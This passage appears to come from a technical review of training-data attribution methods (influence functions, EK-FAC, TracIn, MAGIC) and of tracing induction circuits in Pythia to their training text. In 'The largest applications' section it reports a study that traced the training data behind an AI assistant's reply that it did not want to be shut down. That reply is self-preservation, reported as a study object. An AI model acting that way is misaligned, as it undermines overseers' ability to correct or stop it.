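Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, have since applied the method to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores possible answers to a prompt. Such models tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. Reweighting the training data to reduce this bias raised accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6% on test pairs where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. Accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on pairs where the right answer had the more elaborate style, so the overall score was almost unchanged. The same weights also reduced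 the bias in 2-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of the model.

This largely answers the objection that the method works only in toy networks. But it targeted losses on a benchmark, and the researchers did not identify a circuit responsible for the bias. The evidence that reweighting can control a particular circuit still comes from the 3-million-parameter model.

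## Influence functions and the limits on scaling them

In the HAPAX and patterning experiments, researchers tested which data a circuit depends on by retraining the model on altered data. Each run tests only one change, but a pretraining corpus contains millions of documents that might matter. An influence function estimates the effect of giving any one of them slightly more weight, without retraining the model. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in robust statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

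### Deriving the formula

Suppose training finds the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss $\mathcal{J}(\theta)$ over $N$ examples. Now add the loss on one example, $z_m$, with a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The best weights move to $\theta^*(\epsilon)$, where the gradient must again be zero:

$$\nabla \mathcal{J}(\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0$$

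Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$, and then setting $\epsilon$ to zero, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^*) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla \mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^*)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{J}$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For some quantity $f$ that depends on the weights, such as the log-probability of an answer, the chain rule gives the influence of $z_m$ on $f$:

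$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^*)$$

The last factor, with the minus sign, is the direction in which a gradient step on $z_m$ would move the weights. The inverse Hessian shrinks that step in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving the weights that way would sharply raise the loss on the other examples, and enlarges it in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The first factor is how much $f$ changes as the weights move. Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ corresponds to adding a second copy of the example, and $\epsilon = -1/N$ to removing it.

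A simple example is a single number $\theta$ fitted to ten observations by least squares, which makes $\theta^*$ their mean. If the mean is 5, one observation is 14, and the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$, then the Hessian is 1 and the gradient for that observation is −9, so $d\theta^*/d\epsilon$ is 9. The formula predicts that removing the observation will lower the mean by 0.9, to 4.1. The actual mean of the other nine is 36/9, or 4.0. The prediction is slightly off because the formula is a linear approximation at $\epsilon = 0$, and the true response is curved.

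*Concept Influence* (2026) explains that $f$ can be any differentiable function of the weights, so it could measure a circuit instead of an output. Mechanistic data attribution is based on this idea.

### What the formula estimates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. Both assumptions usually fail for neural networks. The loss is flat in some directions, so the Hessian has no inverse. Researchers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the gradient is not zero and the curvature may be negative in some directions. In those directions, the formula would move the weights the wrong way.

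The usual remedy is to replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. Here $G$ is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which is computed by approximating the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights near the current checkpoint. For the usual loss functions, $G$ has no negative curvature. The damping term $\lambda I$ adds a little curvature in every direction, which makes the sum invertible.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what this altered formula estimates. They call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF):

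$$\theta^s(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D\big(h(\theta,x_i),\,h(\theta^s,x_i)\big) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta^s$ is the finished model's weights, whether or not they are at a minimum, and $h(\theta,x_i)$ is the output on training input $x_i$. The first term, a Bregman divergence, penalises outputs that differ from the finished model's. For the usual language-model loss, this amounts to replacing the true labels with the finished model's own predictions. The last term keeps the weights close to $\theta^s$. The PBRF describes how the finished model would change if it were adjusted to do better on $z_m$ while changing its other predictions and its weights as little as possible.

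This is quite different from training a new model with $z_m$ added or removed. Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with the measured change in test loss after removing single examples from the training data of five image classifiers. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the estimates put the examples in exactly the right order:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished weights | PBRF |
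|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The experiments removed only 20 examples per network, so the individual figures are rough, but the estimates clearly carry almost no information about the results of retraining from scratch. Most of the mismatch came from three differences between the PBRF and retraining: starting from the finished weights, damping, and stopping before convergence. The linear approximation and the approximate matrix inversion contributed much less. In small transformer language models, stopping before convergence contributed the most.

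Earlier researchers had called influence estimates in deep networks "fragile". Bae and colleagues reply that the estimates accurately approximate a different quantity, the PBRF, which is good enough for purposes such as finding mislabelled examples. That seems right, but the PBRF is less useful for studying circuits. The claim that certain text produced the induction circuit is about what would have happened in a new training run, whereas the PBRF starts from a model that already has the circuit and penalises any large change. For this reason, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), who applied the method to much larger models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, expect it to miss "the formation of complex circuits".

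### Approximating the curvature

Even the altered formula is impractical to compute exactly. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, and its block of the curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of them, about $2.8\times10^{14}$ in total. At four bytes per entry, storing that block would take over a petabyte. Koh and Liang avoided storing the matrix by solving for the product $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f$ step by step. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and an accurate answer often takes thousands of steps.

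Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) is much cheaper because it uses the form of a layer's gradient. If $a$ is the vector of inputs to the layer and $s$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, the gradient for the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$ is $s_i a_j$. K-FAC then makes two approximations: it treats different layers as independent, and it treats $a$ and $s$ as independent of each other. The curvature block for a layer becomes

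$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes ss^\top\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]\otimes\mathbb{E}[ss^\top] = A\otimes S$$

where $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. Each factor is 4,096 by 4,096, so the two together have about $3.4\times10^7$ entries, roughly eight million times fewer than the full block. Inverting the block only requires inverting the two factors.

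The second approximation can be poor. For example, suppose a layer has a single weight, and $a$ and $s$ are both 2 on half the data and both 0 on the rest. The true curvature is the average of $a^2s^2$, which is 8, but K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $s^2$ and gets 4. Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) reduces this error. It keeps the directions that K-FAC finds (the eigenvectors of $A \otimes S$) but measures the curvature along each one from the data, which gives the correct value of 8 in this example. For the large layer, EK-FAC must store another 16.8 million numbers.

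Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC and the step-by-step method against the PBRF and found EK-FAC about as accurate and far faster. This comparison shows that EK-FAC approximates the PBRF well, but it does not test how well the PBRF predicts retraining.

They also applied it only to the MLP layers and treated the attention weights as fixed. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that leaving out attention lowered the accuracy of the estimates from 0.612 to 0.523 in a language model with about 1.6 million parameters in its attention and MLP layers. The attention weights made up 25% of the parameters and contributed 14.5% of the total influence. That loss may be acceptable for tracing facts, which models seem to store largely in MLP layers, but an induction circuit consists of attention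 heads, so leaving out attention excludes the weights of most interest.

### A gradient for every training sequence

With EK-FAC, the first half of the calculation takes little compute. Researchers fit the curvature once, compute $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f$ once for each query, and take its dot product with the gradient of every candidate training sequence. Computing those gradients for a whole pretraining corpus costs about as much as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars. A naive implementation recomputes the gradients for every query.

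Filtering the candidate sequences reduces the computation. Grosse and colleagues used a keyword-matching score to choose 10,000 sequences for each query and computed gradients only for those. As they point out, this hides the most interesting cases, where the model generalises from text that shares few words with the query. Filtering by keyword would also be a poor way to look for the origins of an induction circuit, because such a circuit works on any repeated tokens.

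Their other method reuses each training gradient for many queries. To hold hundreds of queries in memory, they compress each query's matrix to rank 32, which takes 64 times less space for the 4,096-by-4,096 layer. Scores computed from the compressed matrices were almost the same as those from the full ones.

Projection compresses the training gradients. Multiplying each gradient by a suitable random matrix gives a vector with far fewer entries and roughly preserves dot products, so researchers can store the results and reuse them for later queries. They still have to compute every gradient once.

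The last option is to score only a sample of the corpus. Whether this works depends on how common the relevant data is. A 1% sample will probably miss the one document that states an obscure fact. But repeated token pairs are common, so even a small sample would include many that could have helped build the induction circuit. In that case, the average score for a type of text is more useful than the score of any single document.

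### Methods that follow the training run

A different way round the Hessian's problems is to use the training history. One step of gradient descent on $z_m$ with learning rate $\eta_t$ lowers the loss on a query $z_q$ by about $\eta_t$ times the dot product of their gradients. TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds this up over several checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z_m,z_q) = \sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_q,\theta_t)^\top\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta_t)$$

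TracIn needs no curvature matrix and no convergence, but it ignores what later training does to the change. An unrolled method keeps track of this. For an example that the model sees at step $k$ of $T$, the estimated rise in the query's loss from leaving it out is

$$\eta_k\; g_q^\top\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\; g_m$$

where $g_m$ is the gradient of the example's loss at step $k$, $g_q$ is the gradient of the query's loss at the end of training, and $H_t$ is the Hessian at step $t$. With a learning rate of 0.1, a change in a direction with curvature 2 shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at each step, so after 20 steps only about 1% of it is left. In a direction with curvature −0.5, it grows by 5% a step and is 2.7 times as large after 20. Negative curvature is likely when a circuit is about to form, because each part makes the others more useful. A small early push may therefore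 matter a lot, and TracIn would not register it.

TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats the trained network as a linear model whose inputs are randomly projected gradients, because influence is easy to calculate for a linear model. It then averages the results over several separately trained networks. Barez and colleagues class TRAK with methods that estimate the effect of retraining.

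*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the unrolled derivative exactly. It gives every training example a weight and differentiates the final measurement with respect to these weights, back through every optimiser step. The obvious implementation, as *GUILD* (2026) describes it, would save the model after every step and work backwards through the saved copies, which takes far too much storage. *MAGIC* uses the REPLAY algorithm, which keeps some of the copies and recomputes the others.

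| Method | Curvature | Training history | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC influence | Approximate, at one checkpoint | None | A gradient for every candidate sequence |
| TracIn | None | Several checkpoints | The same at every checkpoint used |
| TRAK | Approximate, from compressed gradients | Final weights of several runs | Training several models, plus gradients for each |
| MAGIC | Exact, at every step | The whole run | Roughly another training run for every query |

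The main obstacle for MAGIC is the computation needed for each query. One backward pass can handle any weighted combination of queries, so Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation by choosing a few informative combinations and estimating the individual results from those. Their methods did better than the alternatives for the same number of passes, on an image classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model. Someone studying a circuit may not need this, since the formation of one circuit can be a single query.

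MAGIC also requires that a small change in the data weights produce a proportionately small change in the result. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training procedures do not have this property, although researchers can often modify them so that they do.

### The largest applications

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters, searching a fraction of the pretraining corpus. In one test, they looked for the sequences that most influenced an AI assistant's reply that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, these sequences mostly shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a spaceship's crew has to leave a computer, Hal, behind. Influence was spread over a great many sequences.

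They also found that a training sequence had almost no influence if the phrases related to the prompt came after those related to the answer. This suggests that the model stored the association in only one direction, a claim about mechanism that interpretability researchers could test by other means.

In 2024, Chang and colleagues introduced TrackStar, which combines projected gradients with an approximate curvature correction. They used it to search a corpus of about 160 billion tokens for data that influenced an 8-billion-parameter model, without filtering or sampling the corpus. Ruis and colleagues then used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, but scored only a sample of the pretraining data.

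Recent work tends to use smaller models and ask more specific questions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses influence functions to look for sentences that help a model learn a grammatical rule without being examples of it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens so that they could check influence scores against retraining, a check that none of the largest studies made. Their whole project took 1,730 GPU-hours.

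### Tests against retraining

The best results come from MAGIC. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of 1% of the training data, retrained with everything else fixed, and compared the actual losses with those predicted by MAGIC and by existing methods, including TRAK and EK-FAC. For a small image classifier, the average rank correlation was 0.96 with MAGIC and 0.25 with existing methods. For the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97 with MAGIC, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

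The exact derivative predicted retraining almost perfectly, which is evidence that influence can be a workable idea in deep networks. The failure of the approximations must therefore come from how they estimate that derivative or from their estimating something else. The comparison is a little unfair to TRAK, which is designed to predict the average result over many runs rather than the result of one particular run. Another caveat is that the language-model test covers fine-tuning, which is much shorter than pretraining and starts from a model that already has most of its circuits.

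Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give reason to think pretraining would be harder for unrolled methods that use less compute. They left one example out of a single update, retrained from there, and compared the results with two estimates. One estimate assumes plain gradient descent, as most such methods do, and the other follows AdamW, the optimiser they had used.

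| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small MLP | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small MLP | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimiser helped in every setting. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. Induction circuits form early in pretraining, when the learning rate is high and most of the run is still to come, so both factors increase the error in tracing them from the finished model. Ending the calculation at a checkpoint soon after the circuit forms should reduce this error, since it leaves far fewer steps over which it can build up.

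Sindlinger and colleagues tested something closer to what interpretability researchers want to know. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any sentence that had a chosen property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("the boy hurt himself"). They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences had the property. To isolate the property, they ranked training sentences by how much more each influenced the correct test sentence than an incorrect version.

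At best, 86% of the top ten had the property for sentences like "There are few cars", compared with 51% for two other grammatical rules, 35% for facts and 30% for reflexives. K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did slightly better on facts, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest. BM25, an ordinary keyword search, found reflexives with 100% precision but did worse than the best influence method on facts and two of the grammatical rules.

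A low score here is not necessarily a mistake, because many of the other influential sentences were relevant in a less direct way, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for a reflexive. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. But the filtering had also removed many sentences that mentioned only one, so some of the apparent misses may have been necessary for learning the fact. Before filtering, the model learned about 660 of the facts its corpus supported. It still learned about 400 of them without the sentences that mentioned both things, though the filter may have missed some of those sentences.

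The same reply applies to earlier negative results on language models. Sindlinger and colleagues report that TrackStar was worse than BM25 at finding text that states a given fact, and that in the study by Ruis and colleagues the documents supporting a fact were among the top 500 only 30–55% of the time. These findings show that influential text often does not state the fact. Ranking such text highly would be an error only if removing it had no effect, and neither test checked that.

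Some of the misses look like artefacts. In the Wikipedia model, 22% of the top ten were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which stops sequences with large gradients from dominating but gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. They also used only one random seed and did not retrain without the specific high-scoring sentences. Their results show that influence scores tend to find the right kind of data, but do not establish whether the highest-scoring sentences matter most.

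None of these tests uses influence scores to predict the effect of removing the data that a circuit depends on, and then removes that data. Such a prediction would probably fail. Thousands of repeated passages can each help to build an induction circuit, so removing any one of them would barely change how the circuit forms. Each passage therefore has a tiny influence, but the sum of these influences need not predict the effect of removing all the passages, because the effect may be small until too few are left. Bae and colleagues found that the error of the linear prediction rose sharply as they removed more examples.

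### One run or the average of many

Training the same network on the same data gives a different model each time if the starting weights or the order of the data change. Let $f(w)$ be the result of a run with data weights $w$, and $\hat f(w)$ a prediction of it. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w)-f(w))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)])^2\big]$$

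A better method can reduce the first part. The second is variation between runs that differences in data don't explain, and it can be much larger than the effect of a single document. Suppose a document lowers a loss by 0.001 on average, and the loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. Researchers would need about 5,000 pairs of independent runs, with and without the document, to make the uncertainty in their estimate as small as the effect.

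MAGIC avoids this problem by fixing the starting weights and the data order, which makes the second part zero. It then estimates the example's effect in that particular run. Biderman and colleagues distinguish this from the example's average effect across training runs with reshuffled data, and say that researchers often confuse the two. Data that comes late in training has more effect on the final model, so a document's position influences its effect in a single run but averages out across reshuffled runs.

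In 2025, Mlodozeniec and colleagues proposed a third option, predicting how a change in the data shifts the distribution of results over possible runs. They argue that ordinary influence functions already approximate this shift in some conditions, which would explain why the functions can be useful even though they match individual retraining runs poorly. On this view, the weak correlations that Bae and colleagues found come partly from comparing a prediction about many runs with the outcome of one.

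Claims about circuits can be of either kind. "This text turned head 6 of layer 4 into a name mover" is a claim about one run, and an average over seeds would be meaningless because head 6 has a different role in each. A single run is only weak evidence for a claim about the training procedure, such as "Induction heads form because text repeats itself." To test such a claim, researchers need to average over several seeds, using a measure that does not depend on head numbers, such as the highest prefix-matching score in the model. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging accurate single-run results over seeds gives an accurate average, so MAGIC could be used for both kinds of claim, given enough compute for the extra runs.

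### Influence that changes during training

An influence function gives each example one score, calculated at the end of training. But a model may benefit from an example at one stage and not at another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* follows influence through training with a version of the method that works at any checkpoint, the Bayesian influence function of Kreer and colleagues (2025). Like a susceptibility, it is a covariance over weight settings sampled around the checkpoint:

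$$\text{BIF}(z_i,f) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w),\,f(w)\big)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $z_i$. If $f$ is the loss on another example and the two losses tend to rise and fall together as the weights vary, learning one example should help with the other. If the loss is a simple bowl around one minimum, the sampled weights follow a Gaussian distribution whose covariance matrix is the inverse of $H$, the Hessian of the total loss. The covariance between $\ell_i$ and $f$ is then approximately $\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$, the classical formula. The Bayesian version also works when $H$ has no inverse.

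This method doesn't require fitting a curvature matrix in advance, but each query takes more compute. It therefore suits studies that compare a small set of texts at many checkpoints, while EK-FAC is better for searching a large corpus at a single checkpoint. The experiments on the 14-million-parameter Pythia model used 600 sequences of 55 tokens and 800 samples at each checkpoint.

If the distribution of weights moves from one solution to another, the covariance between the losses on examples $i$ and $j$ gains an extra term:

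$$p\,(1-p)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new solution and $\Delta_i$ is the change in the average loss on example $i$ from the old solution to the new one. Suppose that both losses are 3 under the old solution and 1 under the new one. The extra term is 1.0 when the two solutions are equally likely but only 0.19 when one has a probability of 95%. Influence should therefore peak during the transition, most of all for the examples on which the two solutions differ most. If one loss falls and the other rises, the term is negative, so the influence can change sign.

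The researchers tested these predictions in a small linear network that learned the features of eight living things. It first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally one mammal from another. The example "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" while it was separating animals from plants, but hindered it while it was separating mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" showed a similar pattern. Some agreement was to be expected, because the researchers chose the sampler settings that best matched the retraining results, but a direct calculation for the network gave the same pattern.

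They also removed "dog" for just 100 epochs at different points in training. Removing it harmed "cat" most at around epoch 3,000 and helped it most at around epoch 6,000, close to when the estimated influence reached its two extremes. This is stronger evidence because it shows that the same example had opposite effects at different times in the same network.

In Pythia, the influence of repeated token pairs on each other began to strengthen at around step 128 and peaked at around step 30,000. The early start does not necessarily mean an induction circuit was already forming, since many repeated pairs are common phrases that a model can learn without one. The researchers then trained another model of the same size, saved it every 100 steps, and measured influence between sequences of random tokens in which some parts repeated. Influence between the repeated parts rose suddenly as the circuit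 formed, but influence involving the other parts did not. The heads' induction scores began to rise just before the influence did, so the influence did not give early warning of the circuit.

They then gave repeated patterns more weight for part of the training run. Induction heads formed much sooner if the extra weight came when the circuit was starting to form than if it came earlier. Even a perfectly accurate score for the whole run could not have shown this effect of timing. An unrolled method adds up an example's effects over time, so an example that helps to build a circuit and later works against it could score near zero. That may be the correct total effect on the finished model, but it would hide the example's role in forming the circuit.

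## Tracing a circuit to the training data that formed it

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) used influence functions to find the training text that most affects induction heads and previous-token heads in the four smallest Pythia models (14 to 160 million parameters). The researchers then deleted or repeated the highest-scoring text and retrained the models.

### Scoring text for a single head

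The method replaces the test loss with a probe, a number that measures how well one head does its supposed job. For an induction head, the researchers give the model blocks of random tokens that repeat. At each position $t$ whose token has occurred before, let $y_t$ be the token that followed the latest earlier copy. The probe is the average over these sequences of

$$f = \sum_t \langle r_t,\, u_{y_t}\rangle$$

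where $r_t$ is the head's output at position $t$ and $u_{y}$ is the vector that the model uses to score $y$ as the next token. The probe is high when the head itself raises the score of the token it should copy. For a previous-token head, the probe is the average attention to the preceding token in random text.

The influence of a training sample $z$ on head $h$ is then

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\,\nabla_{\theta_h} f^\top\, \hat H_{h}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h}\mathcal{L}(z)$$

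This is the usual formula with EK-FAC curvature, except that every term involves only $\theta_h$, the head's own weights. A positive score means that giving $z$ more weight in training should strengthen the head. Leaving out the other weights saves a lot of computation. Scoring took 11.6 GPU-hours for the 14-million-parameter model and 384 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Even so, scoring a whole training corpus would take too much compute, so Chen and colleagues scored only the text from a window of training around when the head formed. They defined this window as the period when the head's prefix-matching score climbs from about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5. For the smallest model, they used steps 1,000 to 1,999, which is less than 1% of a full Pythia run but contains about a million sequences. For the other three, they started at step 0. They scored every sequence within each window, in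 case a few rare ones had a large effect. The windows for previous-token heads end 800 steps before those for induction heads in the smallest model and 100 steps before in the other three, which fits the order that the circuit explanation predicts.

### Deleting and repeating the text

The researchers deleted a sample by masking its gradient, so the model processed the text but did not learn from it. They repeated samples by inserting extra copies at a chosen step. For induction heads, each change involved about 10% of the window's sequences (12% for the insertions in the largest model). As controls, they deleted or inserted the same number of random sequences. They otherwise followed the original Pythia runs, including the data order and random seeds.

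Deleting high-influence text delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating it made them form sooner. The random changes made hardly any difference. The results were similar for both kinds of head and all four model sizes. The researchers chose the induction text by its effect on the head's output but measured the outcome by the head's attention, so the result does not come from selecting and testing on the same measure. In the 14-million-parameter model, they also measured how much ablating the head lowered the score of the correct token, and the altered runs ranked in the same order.

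The influence studies in the previous section lacked this test. It is fairly lenient, though, because the scores had to predict only the direction of the change, not the length of the delay.

The altered models eventually reached similar head scores, so the deleted samples were necessary only for the circuit to develop on the usual schedule, although Chen and colleagues describe them as necessary for its development. The other 90% of the text still contained plenty of repetition. In the patterning experiments, where repeated tokens had no weight anywhere in the training set, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. The circuit therefore seems to need repeated text, but not any particular 10% of the training text.

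Two more comparisons show that the scores capture more than the amount of repetition. In one, the probe measured only whether the head attended to the right position, and the text it selected helped less. In the other, the researchers inserted text that matched the high-influence samples in repeated two- and three-token phrases, source and entropy. This text also helped less than the samples did.

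### What the text contains

Influence is concentrated in a minority of samples, with the top 10% contributing up to half of the total positive influence. The highest-ranked text for the smallest model includes:

- an XML file of colour settings, in which each entry contains nearly the same long encoded string;
- a PHP class and a mathematics question written in LaTeX;
- university course records that repeat whole rows of fields;
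- a file that contains little except "Aczg" over and over.

The researchers read these samples but did not count them by type, so it is unclear how much more common XML or LaTeX is among them than in the corpus as a whole. The finding also follows partly from the method, because the probe rewards matching a token with its earlier copy, and Chen and colleagues show mathematically that text with similar matches will tend to score highly. The main evidence that this text helps comes from the retraining.

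They also scored text for the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models. The highest-scoring samples include lists of misspelled search terms, monthly figures and fragments of HTML. The researchers suggest that larger models respond to more abstract kinds of repetition, but OLMo-2 also has a different training corpus, which could explain the difference just as well. Retraining these models would have cost too much, so there is no direct evidence that the text affects their heads.

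### One head or the whole mechanism

In the smallest model, the top three induction heads shared many of their most influential samples with each other and far fewer with three other heads. The researchers then scored the top 100,000 samples for one induction head on every other head, and the scores were about ten times as high for induction heads as for most other heads. This is weaker evidence than the overlap, because a head that does no induction may respond only slightly to any text. The best evidence again comes from retraining, in which text chosen for one induction head also strengthened or weakened the others.

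In the 160-million-parameter model, the same kind of intervention greatly weakened some heads and strengthened others. One head's induction score fell by 0.26. In the smallest model, no head's score changed by more than about 0.1, and most changed in the same direction. As in the checkpoint studies, a researcher who tracked only one head in the larger model could therefore think the mechanism had been lost when it had moved to other heads.

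A more serious problem is that the method leaves out indirect effects. Text that builds a previous-token head also helps the induction head that reads from it, but the induction head's score includes only changes to its own weights. Chen and colleagues considered adding up influence along the whole path, but concluded that this would mix direct and indirect effects. A sample might strengthen the previous-token head directly, or it might do so because an induction head is already using that head's output. Since they scored text for both kinds of head, they could compare the two lists. If the lists differ a lot, the text that formed the induction head explains only part of how the circuit formed.

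### Steady data and a sudden change

Chen and colleagues divided the window into 100-step intervals and found high-influence samples spread evenly across them, even though the heads' scores rise abruptly. In the smallest model, they then replaced the high-influence samples from steps 1,400–1,500 with high-influence samples from earlier or later in the window. These worked better than random replacements, whichever period they came from. Even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in the window, the induction score still rose noticeably.

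They explain this by steady accumulation. Positive influence in the window outweighs negative influence, so the data constantly push the model towards the circuit. Once the model has seen enough tokens, the transition happens spontaneously. High-influence samples carry more of the relevant signal, so they make the transition happen sooner.

The published algorithm scores every sample with one set of weights, so a sample's score does not depend on when the model read it. Pythia's corpus is also shuffled, so we should expect the even spread, as we would for nearly any kind of text. The replacement test did not measure the effect of timing either, because it varied where the samples came from but always gave them to the model during the same hundred steps. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* did vary the timing, and found that extra weight on repeated patterns helped much more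 when the circuit was starting to form.

A threshold measured in tokens also fits the masking result poorly. With 95% of samples masked, the model learns from a twentieth as much text at each step, so reaching the threshold should take twenty times as many steps. There is evidence that the delay would be much shorter. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size $B$ (the number of sequences in each update) and the context length $C$. They trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters and added public Pythia models with up to 7 billion. The number of updates before prefix-matching scores began to rise was approximately

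$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Pythia uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each update, so the formula predicts that the rise starts at about step 390, after 0.8 billion tokens. Masking 95% of the samples is much like making the batch twenty times smaller. That multiplies the number of updates, $U$, by $20^{0.37}$, or about 3, so the model needs only about 15% as many tokens. The number of updates therefore matters as well as the amount of text.

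The formula's predicted token counts have a correlation of 0.986 with the observed counts. This slightly overstates the formula's accuracy, because both counts include the factor $BC$, which varies greatly between runs. Aoyama and colleagues also found no significant effect of model size, whereas the windows that Chen and colleagues chose end at step 1,999 in their smallest model and step 799 in their largest. The formula predicts when the rise starts, not when it ends, and two of Chen and colleagues' four models are smaller than any that Aoyama and colleagues tested. Still, size may matter more in very small models.

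A sudden change does not require any threshold in the data. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied a toy model that reads $T$ random vectors of $d$ numbers and must output a fixed linear function of the last one. It has to learn both the function and where to attend. Let $w$ be its progress on the function and $a$ the extra attention score it gives the last vector. Both start at zero, and early in training

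$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1+a}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \frac{w}{\tau}, \qquad \tau = T\sqrt d$$

so $w = \sinh(t/\tau)$ and $a = \cosh(t/\tau)-1$. After a time of $0.1\tau$, $w$ is 0.10 and $a$ is only 0.005. After a time of $\tau$, they are 1.18 and 0.54. The attention score has grown more than a hundredfold in ten times the time, although the data have the same distribution throughout. Performance hardly changes at first and then improves sharply.

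This is the mutual reinforcement that Nanda and colleagues proposed for induction circuits, in a model simple enough to solve. If the same happens in Pythia, Chen and colleagues are right that the data exert a steady pressure, but its effect accumulates as a partly built circuit, not as a count of tokens. The same text should then have more effect near the transition, as it did in the timing experiment. The toy model also suggests why repetitive text is so useful. If the relevant vector appears $n$ times in the input, $\tau$ is $n$ times smaller. Zucchet and colleagues found the same trends in two-layer transformers, although the exact relationships differed.

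### Predicting the circuit from corpus statistics

Aoyama and colleagues also asked which properties of text determine whether induction heads form at all. They generated training text from the word-pair statistics of web pages while controlling two quantities:

- frequency, $F$, the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token in the same context, which gives an induction head a chance to copy;
- reliability, $R$, how often the token that followed the earlier copy follows the new one too.

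They trained 60 two-layer models, one for each combination. The boundary between models with and without induction heads was close to

$$R = 0.156\,F^{-0.378}$$

If copying is possible at 10% of tokens, it needs to be right about 37% of the time. If it is possible at only 1%, it needs to be right about 89% of the time.

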